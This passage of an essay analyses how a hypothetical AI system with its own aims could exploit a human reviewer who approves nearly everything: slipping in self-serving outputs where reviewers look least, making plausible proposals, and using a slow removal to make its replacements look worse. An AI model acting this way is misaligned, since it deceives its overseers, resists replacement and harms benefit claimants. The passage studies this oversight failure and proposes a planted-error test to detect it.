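Doyle, at least, would notice nothing, because his screen would look the same as before. He would also have a sensible reason to go on approving. Suppose 990 of every 1,000 outputs each gain the office one unit, and the other ten, which serve the system's own purposes, each lose it 20. Approving everything would still leave the office 790 units better off than approving nothing. For the same reason, a superior in Aghion and Tirole's model who doesn't know the facts accepts proposals from a subordinate with different interests.

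The ten bad outputs would also be harder to find than ordinary mistakes. A flawed rule gives the same wrong result to everyone with one high month, so many people complain and a lawyer can eventually see the pattern. A system with aims could put its bad outputs where reviewers look least, or make proposals that officials already find plausible. The Dutch police officers mostly followed advice that matched their intuition.

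There are limits to what it could get this way. Doyle would presumably balk at anything outside the normal range, such as a request to transfer the office's budget. A system that can only refuse or award benefits could do claimants a great deal of harm, but it couldn't take over much else. The same habit of approval is far more dangerous in military targeting, where the normal range already includes killing people.

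The removal of Claude suggests that if a government discovered the problem and ordered its staff to stop using an AI system, some might delay because they liked the tool and had work to finish, even if they had no loyalty to its aims. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, which did nothing to prevent it. A system with aims might use such a delay, for example by making its replacements look worse than they were.

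An office could test part of this now without building such a system. A manager who already plants errors to test reviewers could include some that serve somebody's interest, such as a run of refusals against former employees of one company, and see whether anyone notices the pattern. Doyle would miss it because he sees only names.
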